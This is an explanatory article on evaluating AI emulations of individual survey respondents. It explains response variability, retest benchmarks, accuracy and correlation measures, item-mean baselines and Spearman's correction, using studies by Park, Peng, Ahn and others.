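# Measuring how faithfully an AI emulates a person whose own answers vary

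## What it means to emulate a person whose answers vary

An emulation of a person is an AI system meant to respond as that person, called the target person, would. An item is a question, choice or task given to both of them. Measuring the emulation starts with comparing their answers to the same items, but people don't always answer the same item the same way. Someone who tells an interviewer in January that the government should cut services may say in June that it should keep them. An emulation that answers "cut" both times will match one answer and miss the other, so it is unclear what a perfect score would be.

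Ana, an imaginary survey respondent, answers a three-option question with A with probability 0.6, B with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.1. These probabilities are her response distribution for the item. An interviewer asks her the question on two independent occasions, meaning that she neither remembers her first answer nor tries to be consistent with it. She says A both times with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, B both times with probability 0.09, and C both times with probability 0.01. Her retest agreement, the rate at which she repeats her own answer, is therefore 46%, so she changes her answer more often than she repeats it. She still clearly leans towards A, and someone who chose uniformly at random among the three options would repeat the choice only a third of the time. The interviewer sees only one answer per visit, never the probabilities.

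An emulation can also target a whole population, in which case the response distribution is the share of people who give each answer. This differs from emulating a person. In a town of a thousand people where 600 always answer A, 300 always answer B and 100 always answer C, the response distribution is the same as Ana's, yet everybody agrees with themselves 100% of the time. A town of a thousand Anas would produce nearly the same survey totals, but its residents would often contradict themselves. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026), a study of AI stand-ins for survey respondents, similarly points out that shuffling an emulation's predictions for an item among the people it imitates leaves their average and spread unchanged but assigns each prediction to the wrong person. An emulation in this sense has to give the person's responses, whereas whole-brain emulation would copy the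 brain that produces them.

Much of the interest in such systems comes from survey research. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) lists uses such as piloting a questionnaire or an intervention before fielding it, estimating how people would react to a sudden shock before any data exist, and supporting policy and product design. A pollster can often use a system that predicts a town's overall answers correctly but gets individual residents wrong. An assistant that acts for a user, say by declining invitations or accepting a price, needs to predict what that particular user would have chosen. Some proposals for aligning AI (making its behaviour fit what people want) also rely on predicting one person's judgement, because the system does what it expects a chosen person would approve of after looking into the matter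 properly.

### Three ways to contradict oneself

People often give a different answer when a survey repeats a question months later. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) tabulates answers that the same Americans gave in January and June 1980. One question was whether the country should try hard to get along with Russia or whether trying too hard would be a mistake. Half of the respondents fell in the same category both times (cooperate, middle, tougher or unsure), and 13% switched sides. For typical questions of this kind, the paper puts the rate of identical answers at 45% to 55%, when chance alone would give about 30%.

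At least three things can produce a mismatch, and they would mean quite different things about Ana.

Momentary noise is short-lived variation within a person. Ana's probabilities stay the same, but her answer depends on her mood or on what she happens to think of that day. The 46% applies to this case.

A real change of mind alters the probabilities themselves. Suppose Ana reads something in March that permanently changes her probabilities to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Her January and June answers then agree with probability 0.18 + 0.18 + 0.01, or 37%.

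Measurement error can make a person's recorded answers vary even when their view doesn't. Ana may always favour A but read a vaguely worded question differently on different days, or tick the wrong box. If the record ends up showing A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, two answers drawn from it at random will match 46% of the time, the same as if her view had varied.

So 46% agreement could mean that Ana wavers, or that she has a firm view and the questionnaire is bad. Agreement of 37% wouldn't prove that she changed her mind either, since a steady distribution of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 gives 36%. As Zaller and Feldman point out, two askings cannot separate lasting change from random fluctuation. A third asking helps, because drift should make answers four years apart agree less often than answers two years apart, while noise should leave the two rates about the same. But it won't separate noise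 in Ana from error in the questionnaire, because both can produce the same pattern of answers.

### The dispute over unstable answers

Political scientists have argued about this since 1964, when Philip Converse published an analysis of Americans interviewed in 1956, 1958 and 1960. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) reviews his reasoning. Correlations between a person's answers two years apart were low, around 0.3 to 0.5. Converse doubted that people were changing their minds, because the national totals hardly moved, and huge numbers of individual changes would have had to cancel out almost perfectly. He also noted that the four-year correlations were typically as high as the two-year ones.

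He proposed instead a "black-and-white" model, in which some people hold a fixed opinion on an issue and everyone else has none and answers more or less at random to oblige the interviewer. If so, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 must belong to the random group, and their 1958 answers should not help predict their 1960 answers. This prediction held almost perfectly for a question about power and housing. The other questions came close, and a small number of people who had really changed their minds apparently accounted for the difference.

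Under this model, a population average can mislead when the goal is to emulate one person. If 19% of a population always repeat their answer and 81% pick at random among three options, then 0.19 + 0.81/3 = 46% of the population will repeat themselves. That matches Ana's figure, but nobody in this population is like her, because each person repeats their answer either every time or about a third of the time.

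In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Achen (1975) estimated how much error came from vague wording and vague response categories, applied the estimate to the main earlier study, and concluded that this vagueness accounted for nearly all the inconsistency. Converse argued against this kind of explanation on the grounds that the same team had written reliable questions on other subjects, and that political elites gave orderly replies to the same simple items. Smith considers the argument from elites weak, because Converse had no repeated interviews with American elites and the items they answered often differed from the public's. Smith also thinks that dividing people into those with attitudes and those without imposes a sharp line on a continuum. That seems right. Ana, for example, has a leaning but would fall on neither side of the line.

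Zaller and Feldman (1987), in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, described the debate over why survey answers vary as one between "vague minds" and "vague questions", and thought both sides had missed something. Interviewers telephoned 457 people in May 1987 and 360 of them again in June, asking three policy questions and what came to mind about each. Roughly 40% of people raised considerations on both sides of an issue within a single interview, and about two thirds did over the two interviews. These people had opinions, sometimes conflicting ones. The study is better evidence that people are ambivalent than that ambivalence makes them change their answers, because answers to its three policy questions happened to be unusually stable.

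Their 1992 theory builds on this finding. It holds that people carry around a mix of partly conflicting considerations and answer from whichever come to mind most readily. Ana's 0.6 would then be roughly how often the considerations that come to mind favor A. The theory also explains why small features of a questionnaire affect answers so much. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman cite, 37% of respondents would let communist reporters into the United States. The figure was 73% among respondents who had first considered whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia.

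More recent estimates still find plenty of instability, though few would now describe it as Converse did. Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan (2018), in *Decomposing public opinion variation into ideology, idiosyncrasy and instability*, attribute about three sevenths of the variation in Americans' opinions on prominent issues to response instability, one seventh to a single ideological dimension, and the remaining three sevenths to a person's own idiosyncratic preferences. These preferences matter for emulating an individual, because knowing that Ana is a conservative won't reveal them. *Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice*, a 2026 book based on British panel data, finds some support for the view that many citizens lack stable opinions, but also finds that meaningful opinions that fit no ideology are widespread. Instability also appears outside opinion questions, in conjoint experiments,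 where people choose between profiles with varying features. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, repeated eight prominent studies of this type and concluded that much of the variation in answers was effectively random noise.

Lasting changes of mind seem to be the smallest of the three causes, at least for attitudes measured in surveys over a few years. Kiley and Vaisey's *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* examined whether people have settled dispositions or actively update their views in response to new information, using 183 items from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. The pattern was complicated, but it fitted settled dispositions better.

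It remains unclear how much of the rest comes from the person and how much from the questionnaire. Nepaul and Stern (2026), in *A Dynamic Discrete Choice Approach to Attitude Stability and Constraint*, find that volatile sources account for 66% to 82% of the variance in four issue attitudes in the same survey, including views on immigrants and welfare spending, while stable characteristics account for about 60% of the variance in party identification. But their model combines shifting considerations, random measurement error and differences in how people use an answer scale into one term, so it cannot separate their contributions.

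In their British data, which cover 86,816 people interviewed five or six times each on average, an unusual swing in attitudes such as trust in members of parliament shrank by half in under five weeks. Such a swing lasts longer than random noise but not as long as a change of mind. A researcher who asks Ana again after two days may mistake it for her settled view, while one who asks again after two years will see only noise. What counts as noise therefore depends partly on the time between interviews. In the study by Park and colleagues, participants repeated 79.5% of their General Social Survey answers after two weeks. In 1980, only about half of respondents repeated themselves after six months, although the questions were also different.

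How much a person's answers vary also depends on the question. *Reliability of the core items in the General Social Survey* analyzed 293 items and found that factual ones, especially about demography and religion, were generally more reliable than subjective ones. Ana may well name the same religion every time but change her answer about foreign aid.

Ana's 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 therefore describe one person answering one item, in one wording and setting, over a period short enough that she doesn't change her mind. If the question order changes, the numbers may change too. They also describe her recorded answers, regardless of whether the variation came from Ana or from the questionnaire. Whether an emulation should copy that variation is a separate question.

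### Four questions about Ana

Four yardsticks are in use for judging an emulation, and each asks something different about her.

- Answer-by-answer accuracy: when Ana answered the question, did the emulation give the same answer?
- Comparison with her own retest: does the emulation match Ana's answer as often as Ana herself does when she faces the question again later?
- Match of distributions: over many askings, does the emulation say A, B and C in the proportions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1?
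- Indistinguishability test: can a judge, human or automatic, who sees responses from both tell which ones are Ana's?

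## Scoring an emulation answer by answer

Researchers measure answer-by-answer accuracy in at least five ways, and an emulation can do well on four of them without using any information about the person.

Exact match is the share of items on which the emulation picks the same option as the person. If Ana answers ten questions and the emulation picks her answer on seven, it scores 70%. Exact match suits questions whose options have no order, such as which religion someone belongs to. On ordered scales it gives no credit for near misses, so if someone said "strongly agree", predicting "agree" scores no better than predicting "strongly disagree".

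Mean absolute error is the average distance between the predicted answer and the person's actual answer across all items, so a near miss counts as a smaller error than a wide one. Lower is better. The number means little without the scale, since an error of 0.5 is an eighth of the range on a scale from 1 to 5 but half the range on a scale from 0 to 1.

Distance accuracy is 100 minus the absolute difference between prediction and answer, with both on a 0–100 scale. Each answer is rescaled as 100 × (answer − lowest option) / (highest option − lowest option). Higher scores are better, but poor predictions score surprisingly well. If people's answers are spread evenly from 0 to 100, predicting 50 every time gives an average error of 25 and a score of 75. Random predictions score about 67, and predicting 0 every time scores 50.

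The other two measures are correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and show whether predictions rise and fall with the answers. A correlation across items within a person uses all of Ana's answers and shows whether the emulation predicts higher numbers where she gave higher numbers. A correlation across people within an item uses everyone's answers to one question and shows whether the people who gave higher answers also got higher predictions. The within-person correlation can be high just because almost everybody endorses some statements more than others.

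The literature uses "normalized accuracy" for two different measures. Park and colleagues divide the emulation's accuracy by the person's retest agreement. Ahn and colleagues subtract the absolute difference between the emulation's answer and the person's, on a 0–100 scale, from 100. If a person repeats 75% of her answers on a retest and an emulation matches 60% of her answers, the emulation scores 80% on the first measure. An emulation that misses every answer by 20 points scores 80 on the second. Calling the measures "retest-normalized accuracy" and "distance accuracy" helps avoid confusion.

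### A predictor that ignores the person

Three imaginary people rate three statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). A flat predictor assigns everyone the most common answer to each statement.

| | Free speech matters | Taxes are too high | Bribery is sometimes fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Ben | 100 | 25 | 0 |
| Chloe | 75 | 50 | 0 |
| Flat prediction for everyone | 100 | 50 | 0 |

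A second predictor, the shifted one, gets every difference between the three people right, but its predictions for everyone are 25 points too low on free speech and 25 points too high on the other two statements.

| Measure | Flat predictor | Shifted predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 67% | 0% |
| Mean absolute error | 8.3 | 25 |
| Distance accuracy | 91.7 | 75 |
| Correlation across items, average of the three people | 0.97 | 0.79 |
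| Correlation across people, every item | undefined | 1.00 |

The flat predictor scores best on the first four measures, although it would give the same answers for a stranger. Its correlation across people is undefined, because the formula divides by the spread of the predictions for an item, which is zero here. The flat predictor is better for estimating roughly what these three people think of bribery, but the shifted one is better for finding out which of them is most relaxed about it, because the flat one gives no information about that.

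### What interviews and surveys add

In the November 2026 revision of their study, Park and colleagues applied most of these measures to real people. They recruited 1,052 US adults, with quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. Each participant talked for about two hours with an AI voice interviewer. It followed a script from the American Voices Project, an earlier interview study of Americans' lives, and improvised follow-up questions. The script began with the participant's life story, then covered work, health, money, religion and politics. Participants then filled in the core of the General Social Survey and a 44-item personality questionnaire, and played five economic games for real money.

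The researchers gave a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, material about one participant at a time and told it to answer as that person. They compared five kinds of material: demographics, a short self-description, the participant's other survey answers, the interview transcript, and the transcript and survey answers together. They always withheld the answer the model had to predict, and they dropped 27 of the 177 survey questions because the interview had asked nearly the same thing. With those questions left in, the interview-based emulation would have scored 72.4% instead of 69.4%.

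The remaining 150 questions gave these exact-match scores.

| Method | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Commonest answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Self-description | 59.7% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Fine-tuned model, demographics | 62.2% |
| Decision trees, demographics and survey answers | 72.6% |
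| Fine-tuned model, interview and survey answers | 75.2% |

The methods in the last three rows had an advantage because they learned from other participants' answers to the same questions they had to predict. The fine-tuned model is Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model that the researchers trained on those answers and tested on people left out of the training. Given the same interviews and survey answers but without that training, it scored 69.0%.

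Emulating people from only demographics scored 60.4%, barely above the 59.3% from giving everybody the most common answer. The gain is small mainly because age, race, gender and political leaning don't determine how someone answers most of these questions. Even a model trained on a thousand people's answers to the same questions reached only 62.2% from demographics alone. The interview and the survey answers each did better, and combining them scored about three points higher than using either one. Interviews helped more with background, work and religion, and survey answers helped more with attitudes.

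Some of the gain comes from looking up answers people had already given. Park and colleagues had a model read 200 interview transcripts and mark which survey questions each one answered. By its marking, interviewees on average stated the answer to about 10% of the questions, and stated or implied it for about 41%. They stated the answer to 32% of the questions about facts and behaviour but only 2% of those about political attitudes and votes. On questions whose answers they neither stated nor clearly implied, the interview-based emulation still beat the demographic one by 5 points. The survey-based emulation also had answers to similar questions. For example, when it had to predict a person's view of sex before marriage, it already had that person's view of sex between teenagers. An emulation is supposed to use what it has, but the 72.8% applies to questions fairly close to the material the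 researchers collected.

The emulation still scored 67.1% with a random 80% of the two-hour interview transcript removed. With a bullet-point summary in place of the transcript, it scored 68.7%, so the person's way of speaking contributed very little beyond the facts.

### Personality and economic games

The personality questionnaire gives a score from 1 to 5 on each of five traits, and Park and colleagues correlated predicted and actual scores across the five traits within each person. Emulations based on demographics alone had a correlation of 0.73, but their mean absolute error was 0.65, the same as the error from predicting the sample's average for everyone. Presumably most people score higher on certain traits than on others, and a model can reproduce that pattern without any information about the individual. Emulations based on interview plus survey answers had a correlation of 0.86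 and an error of 0.47, so the richer material did help. Interview and survey emulations had nearly equal correlations, 0.83 and 0.82, but errors of 0.57 and 0.49. The interview emulations therefore predicted how a person's trait scores compare with one another about as well as the survey emulations did, but predicted the scores themselves less accurately.

The emulations did poorly on the economic games. These included the dictator game, in which a player decides how much of a sum to give to somebody else, and the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. On a scale from 0 to 1, predicting the sample's average for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The five emulations had errors between 0.27 and 0.29, and the differences among them were not statistically significant. The model fine-tuned on interviews and survey answers had an error of 0.24, but it achieved this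 by giving nearly everyone the same answer. Giving everyone the same answer can produce a smaller absolute error than predicting the average, because the single answer that minimizes absolute error is the median.

In the games, which emulation does better also depends on the correlation a researcher picks. Across the five games within each person, the demographic emulation had a correlation of 0.56 and the interview-plus-survey emulation 0.45, so the richer material seemed to do harm. Across people within each game, the order reversed, with 0.04 for demographics and 0.11 for interview plus survey. The within-person correlation largely rewards knowing which games make people hand over more money. To measure how well an emulation predicts who is generous, a researcher needs the within-game correlation, and neither emulation predicted this well.

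Park and colleagues published the first version of this study in 2024 as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, using the older model GPT-4o. Its headline retest-normalised result, which other papers still quote, was that the emulations reproduced participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own. On the 150 questions in the revision, GPT-4o matches 65.6% of answers with the interviews. With demographics alone it matches 56.2%, which is 3 points worse than giving everyone the most common answer. The headline result didn't include a score for that baseline, which would be about 75% by the same ratio on the revision's figures.

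### High accuracy with low correlation

In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 preregistered studies on members of a US panel and on emulations of the same people. They built each emulation by giving GPT-4.1 the person's earlier answers to about 500 questions on demographics, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The studies produced 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. Average distance accuracy was about 75 out of 100, which seems to contradict the average correlation of about 0.2 across people within an outcome.

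The accuracy of 75 is less impressive than it seems, since random answers scored 63 on the same outcomes. Emulations built from 14 demographic facts were also about as accurate as those built from the full record, with no statistically significant difference. The correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, which chance can't explain, so the 0.2 is a little more meaningful than it looks. Peng and colleagues estimated that a conventional machine-learning model would need actual answers from about 180 participants in each new study to match it.

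The two figures are consistent. A flat predictor that gives everyone the item's average has a root-mean-square error equal to the standard deviation of people's answers. Using optimally scaled predictions that correlate with the answers at r multiplies that error by √(1 − r²). With r = 0.2, that factor is 0.98, so the error falls by only 2%. In this study a flat prediction is off by about 23 points on average, so a 2% reduction adds about half a point of distance accuracy. Halving the error would require a correlation of 0.87.

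One outcome from the study, a rating of how much people felt a lack of control, shows this. The correlation across people was 0.105 with demographics only and 0.555 with the full record, so the emulation went from nearly useless to fairly good at telling people apart. Distance accuracy rose only 1.5 points, from 89.2 to 90.7, because people's answers were so close together that there was little error left to remove. The error fell by about a seventh, while the formula would allow a reduction of about a sixth.

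Some published correlations are much higher than 0.2. Peng and colleagues point out that Park's 2024 study computed its correlations across questions within each person, so an emulation can score higher by predicting which questions tend to get higher answers. Ahn and colleagues computed this within-person correlation on 133 of the mega-study's outcomes, for everyone with at least ten usable answers. GPT-4.1 had a mean correlation of 0.35. Predicting each answer from the other participants' average, with no information about the person, gave a mean of 0.415.

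### The item-mean objection

Ahn and colleagues base their whole critique on that kind of comparison. They split each answer into the average human answer to the item and the person's deviation from it, and distinguish three levels of fidelity. An emulation has item-mean fidelity if its average prediction for an item equals the average human answer. Distributional fidelity also requires its predictions to have the same spread and shape as the human answers. Individual fidelity further requires each person's predicted deviation to match their actual deviation.

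They then reviewed 77 papers on AI stand-ins for human respondents. Of the 52 that tested them and broadly favoured their use, 35 checked only averages, 11 checked distributions, and 6 compared predictions with each participant's answers over several questions. None of the six reported how well the item mean would have predicted those answers. However, a paper that checked only one answer per person counted among the 35, even if it compared that answer with the same person's, so the review somewhat understates how many researchers look at individuals. The six include the 2024 version of Park's study. Its revision reports the most common answer and the sample average as benchmarks, which addresses much of this criticism.

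Ahn and colleagues made the missing comparison by rescoring predictions in four public datasets: the mega-study by Peng and colleagues; Twin-2K-500, the survey of about 2,000 Americans that supplied the mega-study's participants; ANES, an American election survey; and SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science experiments. The item-mean baseline predicts a person's answer to each question from the other participants' average answer.

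| Dataset | AI model | Accuracy, AI | Accuracy, item-mean baseline | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-study | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| ANES | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The baseline scored higher in every comparison, by 1.1 to 2.9 points. The accuracy formulas differ somewhat between datasets, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

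A model can lose to the baseline and still tell people apart. The shifted predictor orders Ana, Ben and Chloe perfectly, yet it loses to the flat one. The last column, de-meaned R², therefore matters more. It subtracts the average human answer to each item from both the answer and the prediction, pools the results over all people and items, and squares the correlation between them. A flat predictor scores 0. A value of 4.4% means that the predicted deviations account for 4.4% of the variation in the actual ones, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.21. That is close to the 0.2 that Peng and colleagues reported, but the data are largely the same, so the agreement is a check on the arithmetic rather than independent evidence.

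This measure subtracts the human average from the predictions, so an emulation loses points if it gets the general level of an item wrong. The shifted predictor would score only 20%, although it gets every difference between people right. Ahn and colleagues also tried subtracting the model's own average instead, which removes this penalty. That raised the mega-study figure from 4.4% to 5.7%, so wrong levels explain little of the low score.

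A score this low could come from a model that ignores the person and is occasionally lucky. To check, Ahn and colleagues gave every participant's predictions to another participant in the same study, recomputed de-meaned R², and repeated this 10,000 times. The score fell from 4.44% to at most 0.036%. GPT-4.1 was therefore using the information it had about each person, though with little effect. The score also rose with the amount of information, from 0.10% with an empty description to 2.19% with demographics and 4.44% with the full record.

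The records contained more useful information than the AI model extracted. Using the same records, a ridge regression, which is a simple statistical method, reached 9.0% in the mega-study and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500. The comparison isn't fair, because the regression learned from other participants' answers to the same item and the AI model didn't. The best possible score is well below 100%, because part of each deviation is noise that no predictor could match.

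A defender of emulation can similarly object that the item-mean baseline needs other people's answers to the question, and a researcher who already has those may not need an emulation. Some researchers leave such baselines out for this reason. The objection matters in practice, because a new question has no average answer to look up. Park and colleagues give a rough idea of how a baseline would score without the sample's own answers. For the 132 questions where they could take the most common answers from the public 2022 General Social Survey instead, the flat guess scored 56.3%. But the objection doesn't make the accuracy figure evidence about individuals. If a predictor with no information about Ana scores 77, an emulation's score of 76 can't show that it has captured Ana, even if the predictor relied on other people's answers.

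### Whether richer material answers the objection

Emulations based only on demographics have performed poorly against simple alternatives. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested four models, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 10 questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. They compared the models with standard statistical models and a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On the American questions, the AI models at best tied with the lookup table and trailed the statistical models. On the World Values Survey, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the lookup table. Neither giving credit for near misses nor using a larger model closed the gap. The AI models were given only demographics, and Chen and colleagues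 make no claim about emulations with richer material.

Park and colleagues directly tested emulations built from richer material. For 200 participants, they also ran a generic simulation, in which the model had no information about the person. The emulation built from demographics agreed with the generic simulation on 75% of answers and with the actual person on 61%. The emulation built from interview and survey answers agreed with the generic simulation on 64% and with the person on 73%. It also agreed with the person more often than with a prediction from demographics, by 3.6 points, whereas the emulation built from a self-description agreed more often with the demographic prediction, by 15.6 points.

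This only partly answers the item-mean objection, because the generic simulation is a model's approximation of a typical respondent, while the objection concerns the average of real respondents. If the generic simulation gave answers that few Americans would give, a flat predictor that gave everyone the most common human answer could match real people more often than it matched the simulation. It would then pass the test without using any information about the individual.

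The plain accuracy figures close that gap. A predictor that gives everyone the same answer to a question gets its highest possible exact match by picking the sample's most common answer. That approach scored 59.3%, so any higher score must come from telling people apart. The interview-plus-survey emulation scored 72.8%, so it did this to a considerable extent on these questions. Correlations across people also suggest that it distinguishes people. Park and colleagues estimate them at 0.64 for questions with ordered answers and 0.76 for yes/no questions. These figures are not directly comparable with the mega-study's 0.2, because they estimate the correlation between continuous opinions assumed to underlie the answer categories, which is usually higher than an ordinary correlation. They also leave out questions on which almost everyone, or almost every emulation, gave the same answer. Even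 so, the formula alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference from 0.2.

The objection therefore fails for the General Social Survey with rich material, and for personality, where the error fell from 0.65 to 0.47. It holds for the economic games, where the same model with the same interviews did no better than the sample average. A newer model can't be the whole explanation for the better survey results, or the games would have improved too. The more likely reason is that the interviews were more relevant to the survey than to the games. They gave some basis for inferring about four in ten survey answers, but only about one in twenty game choices.

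## Using a person's own retest as the benchmark

People don't always give the same answer when asked the same question twice, so an emulation that matches 72.8% of their answers could not have matched all of the rest. To measure how consistent people are, researchers ask them the same questions again and score the second set of answers as if an emulation had produced it.

Park and colleagues had participants repeat everything except the interview about two weeks after the first round, and retest agreement on the survey questions was 79.5%. A retest-normalised accuracy of 100% means that the emulation matches a person's first answers as often as the person's second answers do.

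The interval between the two rounds can raise or lower the benchmark. People may remember and repeat their first answers, which raises agreement, or change their minds, which lowers it. If Ana neither remembers her first answer nor changes her mind, her two answers agree 46% of the time. If she recalls and repeats her first answer one time in five, agreement rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.46, or 57%. If she instead changes her mind between the interviews, as in the earlier example, it falls to 37%. The two effects can also cancel out. If she changes her mind but repeats her first answer from memory one time in seven, agreement is 46% again.

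Dividing by retest agreement understates the emulation's accuracy if memory has raised that agreement, and overstates it if real change has lowered it. Park and colleagues checked their two-week interval against the General Social Survey's own panels, whose members answer every two years. For 108 of 131 shared questions, participants' consistency over two weeks was higher than the panels' estimated reliability. Questions with low reliability in the panels also tended to have low consistency in the retest. The researchers concluded that their benchmark wasn't too lenient. That seems right, since people have less time to change their minds in two weeks, but better memory of their first answers would produce the same difference, so the benchmark may be too strict.

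The emulation may also have an advantage that the retest lacks. Participants were interviewed and first surveyed in the same round, and the emulation had to predict those first survey answers. A gloomy week could affect both the interview and the answers, so an emulation that picks up the gloom from the interview would predict some answers that the person wouldn't repeat two weeks later. Scoring the emulation against the second set of answers would largely remove this advantage.

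### What a perfect predictor could score

For numerical answers, a little algebra shows how well any emulation could do. Suppose that a person's answer on one occasion is a stable part S plus noise E. The noise averages zero and is unrelated to S and to the noise on other occasions. Reliability, written ρ, is the stable share of the variance in people's answers:

ρ = Var(S) / (Var(S) + Var(E))

Two answers from the same person, S + E₁ and S + E₂, have only S in common, so their covariance is Var(S). Their correlation is this covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. Both answers have the same standard deviation, so that product is Var(S) + Var(E), and the correlation is Var(S) / (Var(S) + Var(E)), which is ρ. Researchers therefore use the retest correlation to estimate reliability.

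A perfect emulation would output S itself. Its covariance with an answer is also Var(S), but S varies less than an answer because it contains no noise. The correlation is Var(S) divided by the product of the standard deviations, √Var(S) × √(Var(S) + Var(E)), which equals √ρ. Squaring the correlation gives ρ, the share of variance that the perfect emulation explains.

For the Twin-2K-500 survey, Ahn and colleagues estimate ρ at 0.612, after subtracting each question's average answer. The formulas then give these limits.

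| Predictor of a new answer | Correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| One earlier answer by the same person | 0.61 | 37% |
| Average of two earlier answers | 0.68 | 46% |
| The stable part itself | 0.78 | 61% |

A person's earlier answer predicts a new answer less well than the stable part does, because the earlier answer carries its own independent noise. Averaging two earlier answers cancels some of that noise. The retest is therefore a benchmark that an emulation can exceed. An emulation's correlation divided by the retest correlation could in principle reach 1/√ρ, or 128% in these data. Exact match can also exceed the retest, since an emulation that always answers A would match Ana 60% of the time, while she matches herself 46% of the time.

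### Spearman's correction

Noise in people's answers lowers every correlation with them, even for an emulation that has captured the person well. The psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction for this in 1904:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the answers × reliability of the predictions)

In the derivation above, noise in the person's answers multiplies the correlation by √ρ, so the formula divides by √ρ to undo this. If the emulation also gives different answers each time it runs, the correlation must also be divided by the square root of the emulation's own reliability.

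Park and colleagues apply the correction to correlations across people. For the emulation built from interview and survey answers, it raises the correlation from 0.64 to 0.74 on survey questions with ordered options, and from 0.76 to 0.82 on yes/no questions. The yes/no questions gain less because people answered them more consistently, with a retest correlation of 0.88 compared with 0.76 for the ordered questions. Nearly all of the correction comes from inconsistency in people's answers, because the model repeats its own answers almost perfectly.

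The corrected figure estimates how closely the emulation tracks people's settled positions, which might be what a researcher wants when ranking people by how religious they are. For predicting the answer a person will give next week, the relevant number is the uncorrected 0.64, because that answer will still contain noise.

The correction assumes that the stable part of a person's answers stays the same between the two occasions, and that the amount of noise is about equal on both. If the stable part changes, the answers look less reliable than they are, and the correction comes out too large. The noise on one occasion must also be unrelated to the noise on the other. This fails when people remember their earlier answers, which makes the answers look more reliable than they are and the correction too small. Finally, the noise must be unrelated to the emulation's predictions, which fails if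 the emulation picks up the person's mood from an interview held in a gloomy week. In bad cases the corrected correlation can exceed 1.

Exact match has no such correction, as Park and colleagues note. How often two noisy answers match depends on the number of options and on how people's answers are spread across them, so no single reliability figure converts an observed percentage into a noise-free one. Dividing by retest agreement doesn't remove the noise, although it resembles such a correction.

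### Where the 85% comes from

The headline 85% in the 2024 version of Park and colleagues' study is the emulations' match rate divided by the participants' own match rate on a retest. Emulations built with GPT-4o from interviews matched 68.85% of participants' answers to 177 survey questions. When participants retook the survey, they matched 81.25% of their own answers, and 68.85/81.25 is 0.85. Emulations built from demographics alone reached 0.71 on the same measure.

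On the revision's 150 questions, the same model scores 65.6%, which is 83% of the retest score. Most of that can be achieved without knowing anything about the person, since always choosing the most common answer reaches 75% of the retest score.

A better score starts from what a predictor can achieve without information about the person:

share of gap closed = (emulation − baseline) / (retest − baseline)

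For GPT-4o with the interviews, this is (65.6 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3), or 31%. The next table gives both scores for the newer results, with the most common answer as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 produced the results in every row except those for the fine-tuned model, the most common answer, random guessing and the retest.

| Predictor | Exact match | Ratio to retest | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
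| Random guessing | 35% | 44% | below 0 |
| Commonest answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned model, interview and survey answers | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| Participants' retest | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The two scores differ most for weak emulations. Age, gender, race and politics achieve 76%, but they take an emulation only about a twentieth of the way from the most common answer to the person's own retest. A reader who sees only the 76% might think they take it three quarters of the way. The richest emulation still does well on the stricter score, closing two thirds of the gap, which is a clearer description of its performance than "92% as accurate".

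The ratio also depends on which questions a survey contains. For the emulation built from interview and survey answers, the ratio is 88% on questions with ordered options, 95% on yes/no questions and 97% on questions with unordered categories. A survey with more yes/no questions would probably give a higher overall ratio, even if the emulation were no better.

Computing the ratio separately for each person can make it unstable. In the 2024 version, the average ratio for correlations in the economic games was 0.66, with a standard deviation of 2.83. The problem is worse for errors, because the ratio is undefined for a person who repeats every answer exactly and so has a retest error of zero.

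Gap-closed scores depend on the choice of baseline. When the baseline is nearly as accurate as the retest, a small difference in a predictor's accuracy changes its score a lot. The retest also sets the 100% mark, so people's memory of their earlier answers, or real change in their views, can distort the score. However, a predictor that ignores the person does score zero if the researcher chooses it as the baseline.

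### Twin-2K-500

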